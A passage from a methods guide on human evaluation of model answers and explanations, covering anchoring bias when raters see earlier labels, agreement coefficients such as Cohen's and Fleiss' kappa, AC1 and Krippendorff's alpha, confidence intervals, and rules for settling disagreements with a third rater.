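Vidal Rodeiro measured how seeing the original marks and comments affected experienced examiners, who re-marked 200 exam scripts in Classical Greek and 200 in English. Each script received one new mark from an examiner who could see them and another from an examiner who could not.

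| Comparison with the original mark | Greek, marks hidden | Greek, marks visible | English, marks hidden | English, marks visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the same mark | 17% | 50% | 3% | 36% |
| Difference of more than 10% of the available marks | 2.5% | 0% | 51.5% | 11.5% |

In English, where examiners had to judge the quality of the writing, hiding the marks produced large differences on about half of the scripts. Most of these disappeared when the marks were visible. Murphy (1979) had already found a considerable effect with a similar design in *Removing the marks from examination scripts before remarking them*. Seeing the marks did not save time, as Vidal Rodeiro's examiners marked five or six scripts an hour in both conditions.

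Vidal Rodeiro also suggests, more kindly, that the first examiner's comments may help the second notice things they would have missed. Both explanations could be true, and we can't tell them apart from the agreement figures. Suppose the first rater labels 100 explanations correct or incorrect and gets 10 wrong. If a reviewer notices three of the mistakes and approves everything else, the two agree on 97 labels, seven of them wrong. A reviewer who approved everything without reading it would agree on all 100. An independent rater who also made 10 mistakes, unrelated to the first rater's, would agree on only about 82 labels, about one of them wrong.

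Training doesn't remove the effect. Berzak and colleagues had their trained students correct the output of two programs that analyse sentence structure. Measured against annotations that people had made from scratch, the programs scored almost the same, 82.3% and 82.1%. But each program came out ahead when measured against corrected versions of its own output, the first by 89.2% to 84.9% and the second by 87.9% to 84.4%.

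People who review a model judge's labels can also be swayed by them, which inflates the judge's score if the evaluator then tests it against the reviewed labels. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 online workers assign themes to excerpts from community conversations. The majority of workers chose 40% of GPT-4's labels when they worked without suggestions, and 81% to 87% when GPT-4's suggestions were on screen. GPT-4's measured performance rose from 0.47 to 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1, although its labels had not changed. The themes were open to interpretation and the workers were not specialists, so experts with a precise rubric may be less suggestible. *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (2019) found that suggestions raised agreement between experts in only one of two fields.

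Dietz goes further, writing that people who see a system's verdict first usually end up agreeing blindly, but the experiment on criminal cases that Dietz cites supports a weaker claim. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people to read witness statements and rate the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. In one case, a supposed AI system gave the wrong verdict. Of the people who judged before seeing it, 66.2% were right, compared with 36.8% of those who judged afterwards. But when the participants had to confirm or change the wrong verdict, only 16.7% accepted it. Another 45% settled on "medium", although some would probably have done so anyway. In a second experiment with clearer cases, judgements also shifted towards the wrong verdict, but few people accepted it outright.

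With three labels, a reviewer might make the same compromise, choosing "partially correct" after seeing the label "correct" on an explanation that seems wrong to them. Judging the case before seeing the AI's verdict did not fully protect people either, as their accuracy dropped from 66.2% to 43.2% once they saw the verdict and could answer again. An evaluator should therefore store each rater's first label and measure agreement on that, even if the rater later changes their mind.

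The design of the grading form can make reviewers less likely to correct errors. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. When participants had to supply a correction for each error they flagged, they made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures, and bonuses for accuracy did not consistently help. A form that asks for a reason only when the reviewer changes a label creates a similar incentive to agree with the existing label. The judges of the Open Proof Corpus had to justify every label, which avoids this problem.

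A model that serves as the second rater should not receive the first rater's label either. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) warns that earlier scores compromise the independence of model judges too.

Review is still a reasonable way to catch slips, as long as the evaluator measures agreement on a separate set of independent labels, as Beger and colleagues did for ConceptARC. Berzak and colleagues combined independent labelling with review. Two people annotated each sentence from scratch, and a different person reviewed each version without seeing the other, so the two versions stayed independent. Agreement rose from 88.3% to 90.3% after the reviews. However, this method requires four people per response.

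### Showing raters possible faults instead of a label

An evaluator may want to help raters without telling them the verdict. After several hundred proofs, the Open Proof Corpus team began showing judges a summary of each proof and a list of up to four possible faults, both written by OpenAI's o4-mini. The team instructed o4-mini to list anything doubtful but not to say whether the proof was correct. Judges reported that the lists made them faster and better at finding errors.

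To test for bias, Dekoninck and colleagues also used o4-mini as a judge and compared how often the human judges agreed with its verdicts before and after the lists appeared. They found no significant difference and concluded that the lists had not biased the grading. They still left the lists out of experiments in which o4-mini selected the best of several proofs, because a shared bias would have been especially harmful there.

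The test can't rule out bias, however. The team did not assign the lists at random, and other things changed over the same period, including the mix of problems and the judges' experience. A small effect would also have been hard to detect. If the judges had graded 400 proofs before the change and agreed with o4-mini on 84% of them, the margin of error on that figure alone would be almost 4 percentage points. Two opposite effects could also have cancelled out, leaving the agreement rate unchanged. Judges might have rejected more of o4-mini's false alarms because they could see the reasons for them, but overlooked more of the errors that o4-mini had missed.

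The comparison also doesn't measure how the lists affected agreement between the judges. Two judges who read the same list may both concentrate on the steps it mentions and miss the same error elsewhere. The 90.4% agreement covers all the double-graded proofs, including those with lists, so it may be somewhat too high. A better test would provide the list for a random half of the double-graded proofs and compare agreement between the two halves. It is safest to treat such a list like the reference solution, which raters open only after recording a first label.

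## Measuring how far raters agree

The *observed agreement* between two raters is the share of responses to which they independently gave the same label. It can be high even when the raters work carelessly, because two people who label at random will sometimes choose the same label. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this chance agreement.

### Observed agreement and Cohen's kappa

In an invented exercise, raters A and B label 100 responses. For the final answers, their labels fall as follows:

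| Final answers | B: correct | B: partially correct | B: incorrect | Total for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct | 78 | 2 | 1 | 81 |
| A: partially correct | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| A: incorrect | 1 | 1 | 11 | 13 |
| Total for B | 81 | 6 | 13 | 100 |

The raters agree on 78 + 3 + 11 = 92 answers, so the observed agreement, po, is 0.92. To find the agreement expected by chance, pe, suppose that each rater had kept the same totals but assigned the labels at random. Both would then choose "correct" for 0.81 × 0.81 of the answers, "partially correct" for 0.06 × 0.06 and "incorrect" for 0.13 × 0.13, which adds up to 0.677. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could be:

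kappa = (po − pe) / (1 − pe) = (0.92 − 0.677) / (1 − 0.677) = 0.75

The explanations give a different picture:

| Explanations | B: correct | B: partially correct | B: incorrect | Total for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct | 40 | 8 | 2 | 50 |
| A: partially correct | 7 | 15 | 6 | 28 |
| A: incorrect | 1 | 5 | 16 | 22 |
| Total for B | 48 | 28 | 24 | 100 |

Here po is 0.71, and pe is 0.50 × 0.48 + 0.28 × 0.28 + 0.22 × 0.24 = 0.371. Kappa is therefore (0.71 − 0.371) / (1 − 0.371) = 0.54.

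Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the level of chance and negative below it. Values between 0 and 1 are hard to picture, and Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, suggest comparing the number of disagreements with the number expected by chance. The raters disagreed on 29 explanations, which is 46% of the roughly 63 disagreements that random labels would have produced, so kappa is 1 − 0.46 = 0.54. They disagreed on 8 answers, where chance would have produced about 32 disagreements, so kappa is about 0.75.

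### Counting near misses for less

Ordinary kappa treats all disagreements alike, while *weighted kappa* gives less weight to smaller ones. If one rater labels an explanation correct and the other partially correct, they may differ only over a missing step, whereas raters who choose correct and incorrect disagree about whether its conclusion holds. With three labels, *linear* weights count a disagreement between adjacent labels as half a full disagreement, and *quadratic* weights count it as a quarter. Weighted kappa is one minus the observed weighted disagreement divided by the weighted disagreement expected by chance.

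| Explanations | Near misses | Correct against incorrect | Linear total | Quadratic total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 26 | 3 | 16 | 9.5 |
| Expected by chance | 40.3 | 22.6 | 42.7 | 32.6 |
| Weighted kappa | | | 0.63 | 0.71 |

The same 100 pairs of labels thus give a kappa of 0.54, 0.63 or 0.71, so a weighted kappa means little unless the evaluator reports the weights. The difference can be just as large in practice. *Rating scales to inform balance exercise difficulty during rehabilitation* compares patients' and physiotherapists' ratings on a five-point scale and reports a kappa of 0.58 with linear weights and 0.74 with quadratic weights. *Kappa statistic considerations in evaluating inter-rater reliability between two raters* recommends reporting both when some disagreements matter more than others.

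The weights should also suit how the labels are used. If the published score counts only fully correct explanations, a disagreement between "correct" and "partially correct" changes the score as much as one between "correct" and "incorrect", while one between "partially correct" and "incorrect" doesn't affect it. It then makes more sense to merge the two lower labels and compute an unweighted kappa. For the explanations above, this gives 82% agreement and a kappa of 0.64.

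Weights also require ordered labels, and "not attempted" has no obvious place between "correct" and "incorrect". Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026) describe a similar problem in *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, where five experts graded a chemistry assistant's output. One scale ran from "below target" through "on target" to "above target". They warn that a weighted kappa is not strictly appropriate for this scale because its two ends are opposite failures, not the worst and best grades.

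### When one label dominates

Kappa can be very low even though the raters almost always agree. Suppose two raters label another 100 invented answers, using only two labels:

| | B: correct | B: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| A: correct | 92 | 4 |
| A: incorrect | 3 | 1 |

Suppose raters A and B label the same 100 final answers as correct or incorrect, and agree on 93. A labels 96 correct and B labels 95 correct, so chance alone would give 0.96 × 0.95 + 0.04 × 0.05 = 91.4% agreement. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only (0.93 − 0.914) / (1 − 0.914) = 0.19. Statisticians call this combination of high agreement and low kappa the *kappa paradox*. Evaluators of strong models will see it often, because most of the final answers will be correct.

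One option is to use a different coefficient, such as *AC1*, which Gwet (2008) proposed in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*. AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. With two labels, the estimate is 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of responses that the raters label correct. Here q is 0.955 and the estimate is 0.086, so AC1 is (0.93 − 0.086) / (1 − 0.086) = 0.92.

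Supporters of AC1 argue that a measure of agreement should be high when people agree. *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1* reports that four pairs of clinicians agreed on 88% to 100% of diagnoses of schizoid personality disorder, while kappa ranged from 0.57 to 1 and AC1 from 0.76 to 1. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* finds that kappa tends to be low despite high agreement once one label covers more than 60% of the cases, and recommends AC1 above that level.

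Kappa also stops measuring agreement when one rater gives every item the same label. It is then 0 however often the raters agree, or undefined if the other rater also gives every item that label. For example, if A labels all 100 answers correct and B labels 97 of them correct, they agree on 97% of the answers but kappa is 0. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms described on social media, reports a kappa of 0 where one annotator gave every item the dominant label.

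Some statisticians consider AC1 misleading because, as Vanbelle and colleagues explain, its formula subtracts the *disagreement* expected by chance from the observed agreement. If two people each label a random 95% of the responses correct without reading them, they will agree on about 90.5%. Their kappa will be about 0, as it should be, but their AC1 will be about 0.90, so a high AC1 doesn't show that raters know what they are doing.

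Kappa therefore seems the better guide to whether raters can tell correct responses from incorrect ones, and its low value in the example is a reason to doubt that these two raters can. They agreed on only one of the eight answers that either of them labelled incorrect. But a low kappa may also mean that the set contained too few incorrect answers to test the raters. If A had labelled that one answer correct, kappa would have dropped from 0.19 to −0.04. If the evaluator only wants the overall share of correct answers, the raters' figures of 96% and 95% are close enough for most purposes.

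The most helpful addition is the *specific agreement* for each label. It is twice the number of responses to which both raters gave the label, divided by the total number of times they used it. In the example this is 2 × 92 / (96 + 95) = 96% for "correct" and 2 × 1 / (4 + 5) = 22% for "incorrect". These figures make it easy to see that the raters agree much more about good answers than about bad ones.

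Published studies often rely on AC1 instead. In *Explanation Needs in App Reviews*, Unterbusch, Sadeghi and colleagues (2023) had pairs of annotators decide whether each of 485 app reviews expressed a need for an explanation. Both annotators said no to 448 and yes to 13, and they disagreed on 24. Agreement was 95%, kappa 0.495 and AC1 0.945, and the team judged its labels reliable based on the AC1. The specific agreement on "yes" was only 52%, which seems more relevant than the AC1 because the labels were for training a program to find the rare reviews that express this need. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) reports a similar gap, with a kappa of 0.411 and an AC1 of 0.846, for a question to which annotators said yes in 11.8% of cases.

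An evaluator who reports the full table lets readers compute whichever coefficient they trust. Failing that, a sensible option is to report raw agreement next to kappa, as *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) does for model judges. Including more difficult questions in the double-graded set also helps, because raters then see more faulty responses, but the resulting kappa describes that harder mix. Stemler (2004) points out in *A Comparison of Consensus, Consistency, and Measurement Approaches to Estimating Interrater Reliability* that kappas from different sets are comparable only if the labels occur in the same proportions.

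### More than two raters, or missing labels

Cohen's kappa works for two raters. For three or more, the usual choice is *Fleiss' kappa*, which has the same formula but counts agreement over all pairs of raters. Moons and Vandervieren (2025) describe the calculation in *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects*. Suppose J raters label each response, and x of them choose a particular label. The share of rater pairs that agree on that response is the sum of x(x − 1) over the labels, divided by J(J − 1). Observed agreement is the average of these shares over all responses. Chance agreement is the sum of the squares of each label's share of all ratings.

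The table shows three raters and five invented responses, far too few for a real estimate but enough to follow the arithmetic:

| Response | Correct | Partially correct | Incorrect | Share of pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

The last column averages 0.733. Raters gave each of the three labels 5 times out of 15, so chance agreement is 3 × (1/3)² = 0.333, and Fleiss' kappa is (0.733 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.60.

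Fleiss' kappa requires the same number of labels for every response, though they need not come from the same people. It treats all raters as if they used the labels in the same proportions. It therefore extends an older coefficient called Scott's pi, although it is often described as an extension of Cohen's kappa. Conger's kappa is closer to Cohen's because it keeps each rater's own proportions. This difference matters when, for example, the same three people label every response and one is much stricter than the others.

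*Krippendorff's alpha* can also handle missing labels, as long as each response has at least two. Its formula is

alpha = 1 − Do / De

where Do is the observed disagreement and De the disagreement expected by chance. To find De, put all the labels in one pool and work out how many of the possible pairs differ. In the example, 75 of the 105 pairs differ, so De is 0.714. Do is 1 − 0.733 = 0.267, and alpha is 0.63, slightly above Fleiss' kappa because the set is so small. For ordered labels, alpha can count near misses for less, as weighted kappa does.

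Suppose one rater never labelled response 5. Fleiss' kappa then has to be calculated without that response, which lowers it from 0.60 to 0.47. Alpha still uses the two remaining labels, with slightly less weight on the response, and drops only from 0.63 to 0.60.

Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, found the same pattern in simulations comparing Krippendorff's alpha with Fleiss' kappa. With complete data, the two coefficients were practically identical in all 81 situations they tried. When they deleted half the labels at random in three of those situations, alpha was off by less than 1% on average and kappa by more than 20%.

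Labels must be missing at random. They aren't when a third rater labels only the responses on which the first two disagreed, because the missing labels are then all on responses where the first two agreed. In that case, an evaluator should compute alpha from the first two raters' labels alone.

### One figure for each part, from the first labels

A single figure for a whole exercise can hide poor agreement on the explanations. In *Beg to Differ*, the study of whether a model's reasoning supports its answer, kappa depended heavily on what the raters had to judge:

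| What the raters judged | Observed agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Which answer the reasoning supports | 80% | 0.70 |
| Whether there is enough information to answer | 79% | 0.53 |
| Whether the reasoning is logically coherent | 69.7% | 0.39 |

The first two rows have nearly the same observed agreement but quite different kappas. The kappa formula implies that chance agreement was about 33% for the choice of answer and 55% for sufficiency. The raters had several answers to choose from, so they were less likely to pick the same one by chance. Ovalle and colleagues conclude that their method captures consistent human judgements. That is fair for the choice of answer but generous for coherence, where the raters disagreed on three responses in ten and chance alone would have produced disagreement on about five in ten.

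Pooling the labels for answers and explanations can even make raters appear to agree beyond chance when they don't. Suppose two raters know that most answers are correct and most explanations are not, so each independently labels a random 90% of the answers and 10% of the explanations correct. Kappa will be about 0 for each part. If all the labels go in one table, however, the raters agree on 82% of them and use each label half the time. Chance agreement is then 50%, so kappa is 0.64.

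Granqvist and colleagues saw some of this effect in their data. Their five experts reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.63 on whether an output was complete, but only 0.12 to 0.27 on its relevance, its clarity and whether the assistant had kept to its task. Those four values average about 0.3, but the pooled figure was 0.54, which Granqvist and colleagues rightly advise against relying on.

The evaluator should also compute agreement before anyone discusses or settles the disputes. In the first example, once a third rater settles the 29 disputed explanations, every explanation will have a single label and there will be no disagreement left to measure. Similarly, two raters who talk until they agree will reach 100% whatever they thought at first. Pressure to agree can do harm even before the main grading. Stemler cites a warning that training raters to the point of forced consensus may make their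 judgements less independent and the scores less valid. *Move Fast and Mend Things* measures agreement at the right stage, using the labels its two annotators gave before they resolved their differences.

### Whether raters agree with themselves

Two raters may disagree partly because each is inconsistent. To measure this inconsistency, the evaluator gives raters some responses a second time without telling them. Granqvist and colleagues repeated five of their 30 questions, so each expert scored 35 outputs on four scales. The experts gave the same score both times in 82% of cases, with a weighted kappa of 0.69.

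For comparison, the average weighted kappa between two different experts was 0.59, so the experts were only a little more consistent with themselves than with one another. This suggests that their disagreement came more from each expert scoring the same output inconsistently than from consistent differences in their standards. The evidence is weak, because the repeats provide just 20 pairs of scores per expert and both figures pool the four scales.

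If the repeats come too soon, raters may remember their first label and give it again, which makes them look more consistent than they are. A gap of several days and a different position in the sequence should help. Repeating 20 to 30 responses would give a much more precise estimate than repeating five, although it adds to everyone's work. It makes sense to repeat mainly explanations, since raters rarely waver over whether a clear answer matches the key.

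### How precise a kappa is

A kappa from 100 responses is an estimate, and another 100 would give a different value. A rough standard error is √(po(1 − po) / n) / (1 − pe), where n is the number of responses. For the explanations in the first example, this is 0.045 / 0.629 = 0.072. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of kappa, from 0.40 to 0.68. For the final answers, it runs from 0.59 to 0.92.

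If the 72 annotations in *Beg to Differ* are two labels each for 36 responses, the same formula gives a range of about 0.09 to 0.69 for coherence. That range includes both very poor and fairly good agreement, so the difference between 0.39 and 0.53 is weak evidence of a real difference in agreement.

The rough formula treats chance agreement as known and works badly when most responses get the same label. The *bootstrap* is a better method. From 100 responses, a program draws 100 at random, allowing repeats and keeping all the labels for each response together, and computes kappa for that set. It does this 1,000 times or more, and the interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the results. If several models answered each question, it is safer to draw whole questions with all their responses, because raters who misread a question may make the same mistake with every model.

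Vanbelle and colleagues found that many statistical packages print a standard error for kappa that is valid only for testing whether kappa is 0, which tends to make confidence intervals too narrow. Gwet, in *Large Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa*, makes the same criticism of the usual standard error formula for Fleiss' kappa. When Zapf and colleagues tested Krippendorff's own bootstrap for alpha, its 95% intervals typically contained the true value only about 60% of the time, whereas the ordinary bootstrap came close to 95%.

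The number of responses to double-grade depends on the precision needed. If two raters agree on about 80% of responses, both need to label about 246 responses to estimate their agreement rate to within 5 percentage points. Adding raters reduces the number of responses needed, but not necessarily the total number of judgements. In an example by Vanbelle and colleagues, three raters need 144 cases (432 judgements) for the same precision, and eight raters need 95 cases (760 judgements).

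### What counts as good agreement

Many papers translate kappa into words using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977:

| Kappa | Landis and Koch's description |
|---|---|
| 0 or below | poor |
| Up to 0.20 | slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | substantial |
| 0.81 to 1.00 | almost perfect |

Landis and Koch admitted that the divisions were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes, but still thought them useful as a guide. People have since treated the terms as more authoritative than Landis and Koch did. In the first example, the same labels give "moderate" agreement on the explanations without weights and "substantial" agreement with either set of weights. The confidence interval for the unweighted figure runs from the top of "fair" well into "substantial".

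Vanbelle and colleagues advise against using the scale at all. They argue that the level of agreement people need depends on the use, and that the descriptions ignore uncertainty. Researchers also apply the descriptions to coefficients that Landis and Koch never intended them for. For instance, Unterbusch and colleagues used the scale to call their AC1 of 0.945 nearly perfect, but *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* describes the scale as inappropriate for AC1.

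A more useful test is whether the disagreement could change the result. If two models differ by 20 percentage points in their share of correct explanations, a kappa of 0.54 may be good enough to show which is better, provided the raters don't know which model they are grading, but it almost certainly isn't if the models differ by 2 points. Stemler describes agreement as a property of the testing situation, not of the rubric, so each grading exercise has to measure its own agreement, even if another study found good agreement.

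#### Agreement on wrong labels

High agreement doesn't prove that the labels are right. Zapf and colleagues distinguish *reliability*, whether other raters would reproduce a label, from *validity*, whether the label captures what the evaluator wanted to measure. Two raters who use the same wrong answer key can agree perfectly while marking correct answers as incorrect.

Faulty explanations carry a similar risk, because some errors are hard for everyone to see. Suppose two raters review 20 faulty explanations, ten with obvious errors and ten with subtle ones. If both raters catch every obvious error and miss every subtle one, they agree on all 20 but are both wrong about ten. Kappa can't be used to detect this, because it is calculated without the correct labels.

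One way to test the raters' skill directly is to mix in some responses with known faults, such as a valid proof in which an expert has changed one step, and measure the share of these faults that the raters find. An expert can also re-examine a random sample of the responses on which both raters agreed, since nobody would otherwise look at them again.

### Reading a low figure

If kappa is low, the first thing to check is whether one label dominates. Granqvist and colleagues attribute much of the low kappa on relevance and clarity to such an imbalance, since the experts' majority vote gave no output the lowest grade on either scale. If the labels are reasonably mixed, the low kappa has three likely causes, each with a different remedy.

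A vague rubric tends to produce disagreements that cluster around one rule. When Granqvist and colleagues' experts graded whether the assistant had kept to its task, the number of outputs each expert marked "below target" ranged from 1 to 13 out of 30. The experts had the same written instructions, so they most likely read them differently. In the invented explanations, 15 of the 29 disputes are between "correct" and "partially correct". The two raters' totals are almost the same, so neither rater is stricter overall, and the evaluator should read those 15 explanations first to see whether the same kind of missing step keeps coming up. If it does, the evaluator should rewrite the rule and have the raters label the affected responses again.

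An unskilled or careless rater usually disagrees with the other raters. Vanbelle and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which five obstetricians classify 20 fetal heart traces as normal or abnormal. Four of them call 6 to 9 traces abnormal, while the fifth calls 12 abnormal. Without the fifth, average agreement rises from 73% to 88%, and kappa from 0.45 to 0.75. By contrast, when *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* left out each of its annotators in turn, alpha stayed between 0.554 and 0.581, close to the 0.571 for the full group, so no single annotator was responsible for the disagreement.

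A rater who often disagrees with the others may be the only one who notices the errors. Before retraining or replacing anyone, the evaluator should test that rater on responses with known errors. This test is essential when there are only two raters, because the evaluator can't tell from their disagreements alone which one is wrong.

Some responses are borderline. Skilled raters who read the rubric in the same way will still disagree about whether a pupil could fill in a certain missing step, and they may change their minds on a second reading. More training won't remove this disagreement, and a more detailed rule may only shift it to other cases. The evaluator can instead show how much it affects the result. In the invented exercise, 40 of the 100 explanations were labelled correct by both raters and 58 by at least one, so the model's share of correct explanations lies between 40% and 58%,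 depending on how the disagreements are resolved.

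## Settling disagreements with a third rater

After two raters have labelled every response and the evaluator has measured their agreement, the disputed responses still need final labels. The usual solution is to call in a third rater. This removes most of the mistakes that only one of the first two raters made, but none of the mistakes they share.

### The procedure

1. Compare the two raters' labels for the final answer and, separately, their labels for the explanation. List every mismatch.
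2. Choose a third rater who knows the subject at least as well as the first two and has not discussed the responses with them.
3. Have the third rater label the disputed part before seeing the earlier labels.
4. Turn the three labels into one by a rule that the evaluator wrote down before the grading began.
5. Keep all three labels, with the reasons for them, next to the final one.

Evaluators need to compare the raters' labels for the answer and the explanation separately, because an overall verdict can hide a disagreement. Suppose one rater labels an answer correct and its explanation incorrect, and the other does the reverse. Neither considers the response wholly correct, so an evaluator who compares only their overall verdicts will see agreement, although they disagree about both parts.

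The evaluator also has to decide in advance which disputes to review. *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026) describes repeated attempts to check an automatic classifier against human labels. At first, the researchers reviewed only the labels that disagreed with the classifier. This inflated the agreement, since a review could turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. In a later attempt, they chose the review rule in advance. A third person reviewed all fifteen items on which the classifier and two annotators were not unanimous, and saw the full text but nobody's labels. An evaluator who rechecked only the labels that hurt a favoured model would create the same kind of bias.

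If one person settles every dispute, that person's strictness affects the result. In the earlier invented exercise with 100 explanations, the model would score 40% correct if the third rater always chose the lower label and 58% if the rater always chose the higher one. Comparisons between models should still be fair if the same person settles the disputes for all of them without knowing which model wrote each explanation.

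Whether the third rater should ever see the earlier labels is harder to decide. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, studied factual errors in chatbots' responses to medical questions. First-pass annotators and a model judge marked possible errors, and medical experts then adjudicated. The experts first judged each section of text themselves, then read the earlier comments and could revise their judgment. They then sometimes reported errors in sections where they had at first seen none. Some of these were presumably real errors they had overlooked, but Cecil and Freedman warn that a compelling comment can also be wrong.

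A third rater can record a first label before reading the reference solution or the other raters' reasons, which are shown without names. If the third rater receives only disputed responses, they can infer that somebody probably found a fault in each one, even without seeing any labels. Mixing in some responses on which the first two raters agreed removes that hint.

### Rules from educational testing

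Testing agencies use several rules to settle disagreements over scores for essays and spoken answers. In the invented example below, two raters give an essay 2 and 5 points out of 6, and a third rater gives it 4.

| Rule | How it works | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Rater mean | Average the first two scores, with no third reading | 3.5 |
| Parity | Average all three scores | 3.67 |
| Tertium quid | Average the third score with the nearer of the first two, and discard the other | 4.5 |
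| Expert judgement | Use the third rater's score, from an expert, in place of both | 4 |
| Discussion | Have the first two raters talk until they agree | Whatever they settle on |

If the pass mark is 4, the essay fails under the first two rules and passes under the next two. In *The relation between score resolution methods and interrater reliability*, Johnson, Penny and Gordon (2000) compared four of the most common rules and found that the choice of rule can change the percentage of papers that pass. Some rules were also associated with higher agreement between raters, but they warn that some of that agreement may be artificial.

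This could happen with tertium quid, which discards the score that fits worst. Suppose raters score essays from 1 to 6 completely at random, and a third rater, also scoring at random, steps in whenever the first two differ by at least two points. The first two scores will be within a point of each other 44% of the time. After the third rater's score replaces the more distant score in each dispute, the two remaining scores will be within a point of each other 89% of the time.

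*Validity evidences for scoring procedures of a writing assessment task* (Elosua Oliden, 2022) compared rater mean, parity and tertium quid on a writing test from a professional setting. Tertium quid did better on measures of reliability, but its scores were a poorer measure of writing as a single underlying ability. Higher reliability is therefore a weak reason to choose a rule without some evidence that the scores are right.

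A third reading can also improve accuracy only slightly. *Analyses of the Adjudication of Writing Essays* (Hill, 2001) used data from Pennsylvania, where more than 1,500 students each wrote four essays. Two separate teams of three scorers marked every essay on five qualities. When a third scorer settled every disagreement on any quality, 79% of the papers needed a third reading. The correlation between the two teams' totals stayed at 0.85, and the share of papers that one team passed and the other failed fell only from 14.0% to 13.3%.

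Judging students on three essays made much more difference. The teams then disagreed on whether a student should pass in 8% to 9% of cases, compared with 12% to 18% for single papers under the various pass/fail rules. A rule that rescored only students just below the pass mark needed third readings for 7% of papers and did as well as any other rule.

Hill's totals add up ten scores per essay, so many disagreements cancel out before anyone adjudicates. Disagreements over a single label can't cancel out this way, so a third rater should matter more to the verdict on one response. But a model's overall score is an average over many responses, so adding questions to the test may make it more reliable than settling every dispute would.

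Palermo's *The Quest for Consistency* raises a different objection, that it is unfair to double-score only 10% to 20% of the answers in a state examination and settle disputes only among those. A student whose answer falls in the sample may have a wrong score corrected, while a student with an equally good answer outside it will not. This unfairness matters less for models, provided that the sample covers every model equally, because nobody's future depends on one label. Palermo suggests either double-scoring every answer or finding weak raters by mixing in answers that experts have already scored, then having other people rescore the weak raters' work.

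#### Rules that suit labels

The first three rules in the table require numbers. An evaluator can score "correct" as 1 and "incorrect" as 0 and average them, but the resulting 0.5 looks like "partially correct", a label neither rater chose. The remaining options are discussion, an expert's label or a majority vote.

*Measuring the impact of rater negotiation in writing performance assessment* describes discussion as popular where resources are limited, because it needs no third rater. Ahmadi's *A Study of Raters' Behavior in Scoring L2 Speaking Performance* reports that studies of resolution methods, including discussion, have had mixed results. Ahmadi instead used discussion to train five raters of spoken English in Iran, and found that it helped them rate more quickly and confidently and apply the criteria better.

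Pressure to agree can make raters less independent, as *Judge Ratings with Forced Agreement* also warns, and the more stubborn one may win. Discussion seems safest when one rater has overlooked an error, since the other can point to the step and both can check it. *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark for AI tutoring systems, combines the methods for part of its labelling. Two annotators first discuss their disagreement, and if they can't reach a consensus, a senior researcher decides.

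Recent medical evaluations often send disagreements straight to an expert. For *Comparative performance of nine large language models on professional Parkinson’s disease tasks*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2026) collected 1,800 responses from nine models to 200 questions. Two movement-disorder specialists rated each response from 1 to 5 on three dimensions without knowing which model had written it. A third specialist independently adjudicated the disagreements, and the main analysis used one final rating per dimension. Xie and colleagues rightly report how often the first two specialists agreed before adjudication. The last column of the table is calculated from their percentages.

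| Dimension | Identical ratings | Kappa, quadratic weights | Disputed ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 88.4% | 0.78 | about 209 |
| Clinical reasoning | 87.7% | 0.86 | about 221 |
| Overall quality | 89.9% | 0.88 | about 182 |

The first two specialists never differed by more than one point, which limited how much the third could change the results. On average, they disagreed on about 23 of each model's 200 accuracy ratings. Settling all of these at the higher score rather than the lower would raise a model's mean by about 0.12 points. The means for clinical reasoning ranged from 4.03 to 4.76, so adjudication could not have reversed the larger differences. But eight of the nine means for factual accuracy lay between 3.80 and 3.96, and the order within that range could well depend on the third specialist.

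The accuracy rating is hard to interpret because it covered the final answer and the explanation together. Between 73.5% and 88.0% of each model's responses received a 4, but when Xie and colleagues later checked only the final answers to the 157 closed-ended questions, 97.2% were right. The specialists were presumably taking off a point for something in the explanations, and separate labels for the answer and the explanation would have shown whether they were.

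### When three raters choose three labels

When raters choose between two labels, the third rater always agrees with one of the first two, so "the third label stands" and "the majority wins" give the same result. With three labels, all three raters can choose different ones, and a majority rule then gives no result.

Evaluators may be tempted to take the middle label as a compromise. But if three raters choose three different labels, the middle one is always "partially correct", whatever the response is like. Suppose that, in an invented case, three raters read a proof:

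| Rater | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A | correct | Every step is valid. |
| B | incorrect | Step 4 divides by a number that could be zero, and the conclusion depends on it. |
| C | partially correct | Step 4 is fine, but step 2 lacks a required reason. |

If the number in step 4 could be zero, the explanation is incorrect under the model rubric. Otherwise, the label depends on whether step 2 needs a reason. "Partially correct" is therefore right only if C is right about both steps, and C's label falling between the other two is not evidence of that. Using the middle label for every such case would also overstate how many partially correct explanations the model produces.

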